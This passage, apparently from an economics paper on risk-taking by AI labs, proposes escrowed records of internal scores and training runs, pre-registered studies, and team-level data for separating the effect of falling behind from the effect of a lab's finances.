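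Labs could reduce both problems by depositing dated records of their internal scores and large training runs with an independent body, which would open them after two years. By then, most of the technical information would have little commercial value. Requiring a record before each large run would also preserve evidence of failed bets.

The most informative decisions would be those that followed a change in only a lab's target or only its payoffs, such as a revised internal test or a new funding agreement. There might be only a few each year, so researchers should choose which ones to study and publish their predictions in advance, as Fernández Domingos and Han did for their main hypotheses.

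Data on individual teams within AI labs could help separate the effect of falling behind from the effect of a lab's finances. A lab's coding team may trail its rivals while its video team leads, although both have the same chief executive and cash. If the coding team chose riskier projects than the video team, the lab's finances could not explain the difference. Researchers would still have to check whether the coding team had run out of safe improvements. An agreement to share such data is conceivable, since Cockburn and Henderson persuaded ten competing drug companies to share data on individual research programs.
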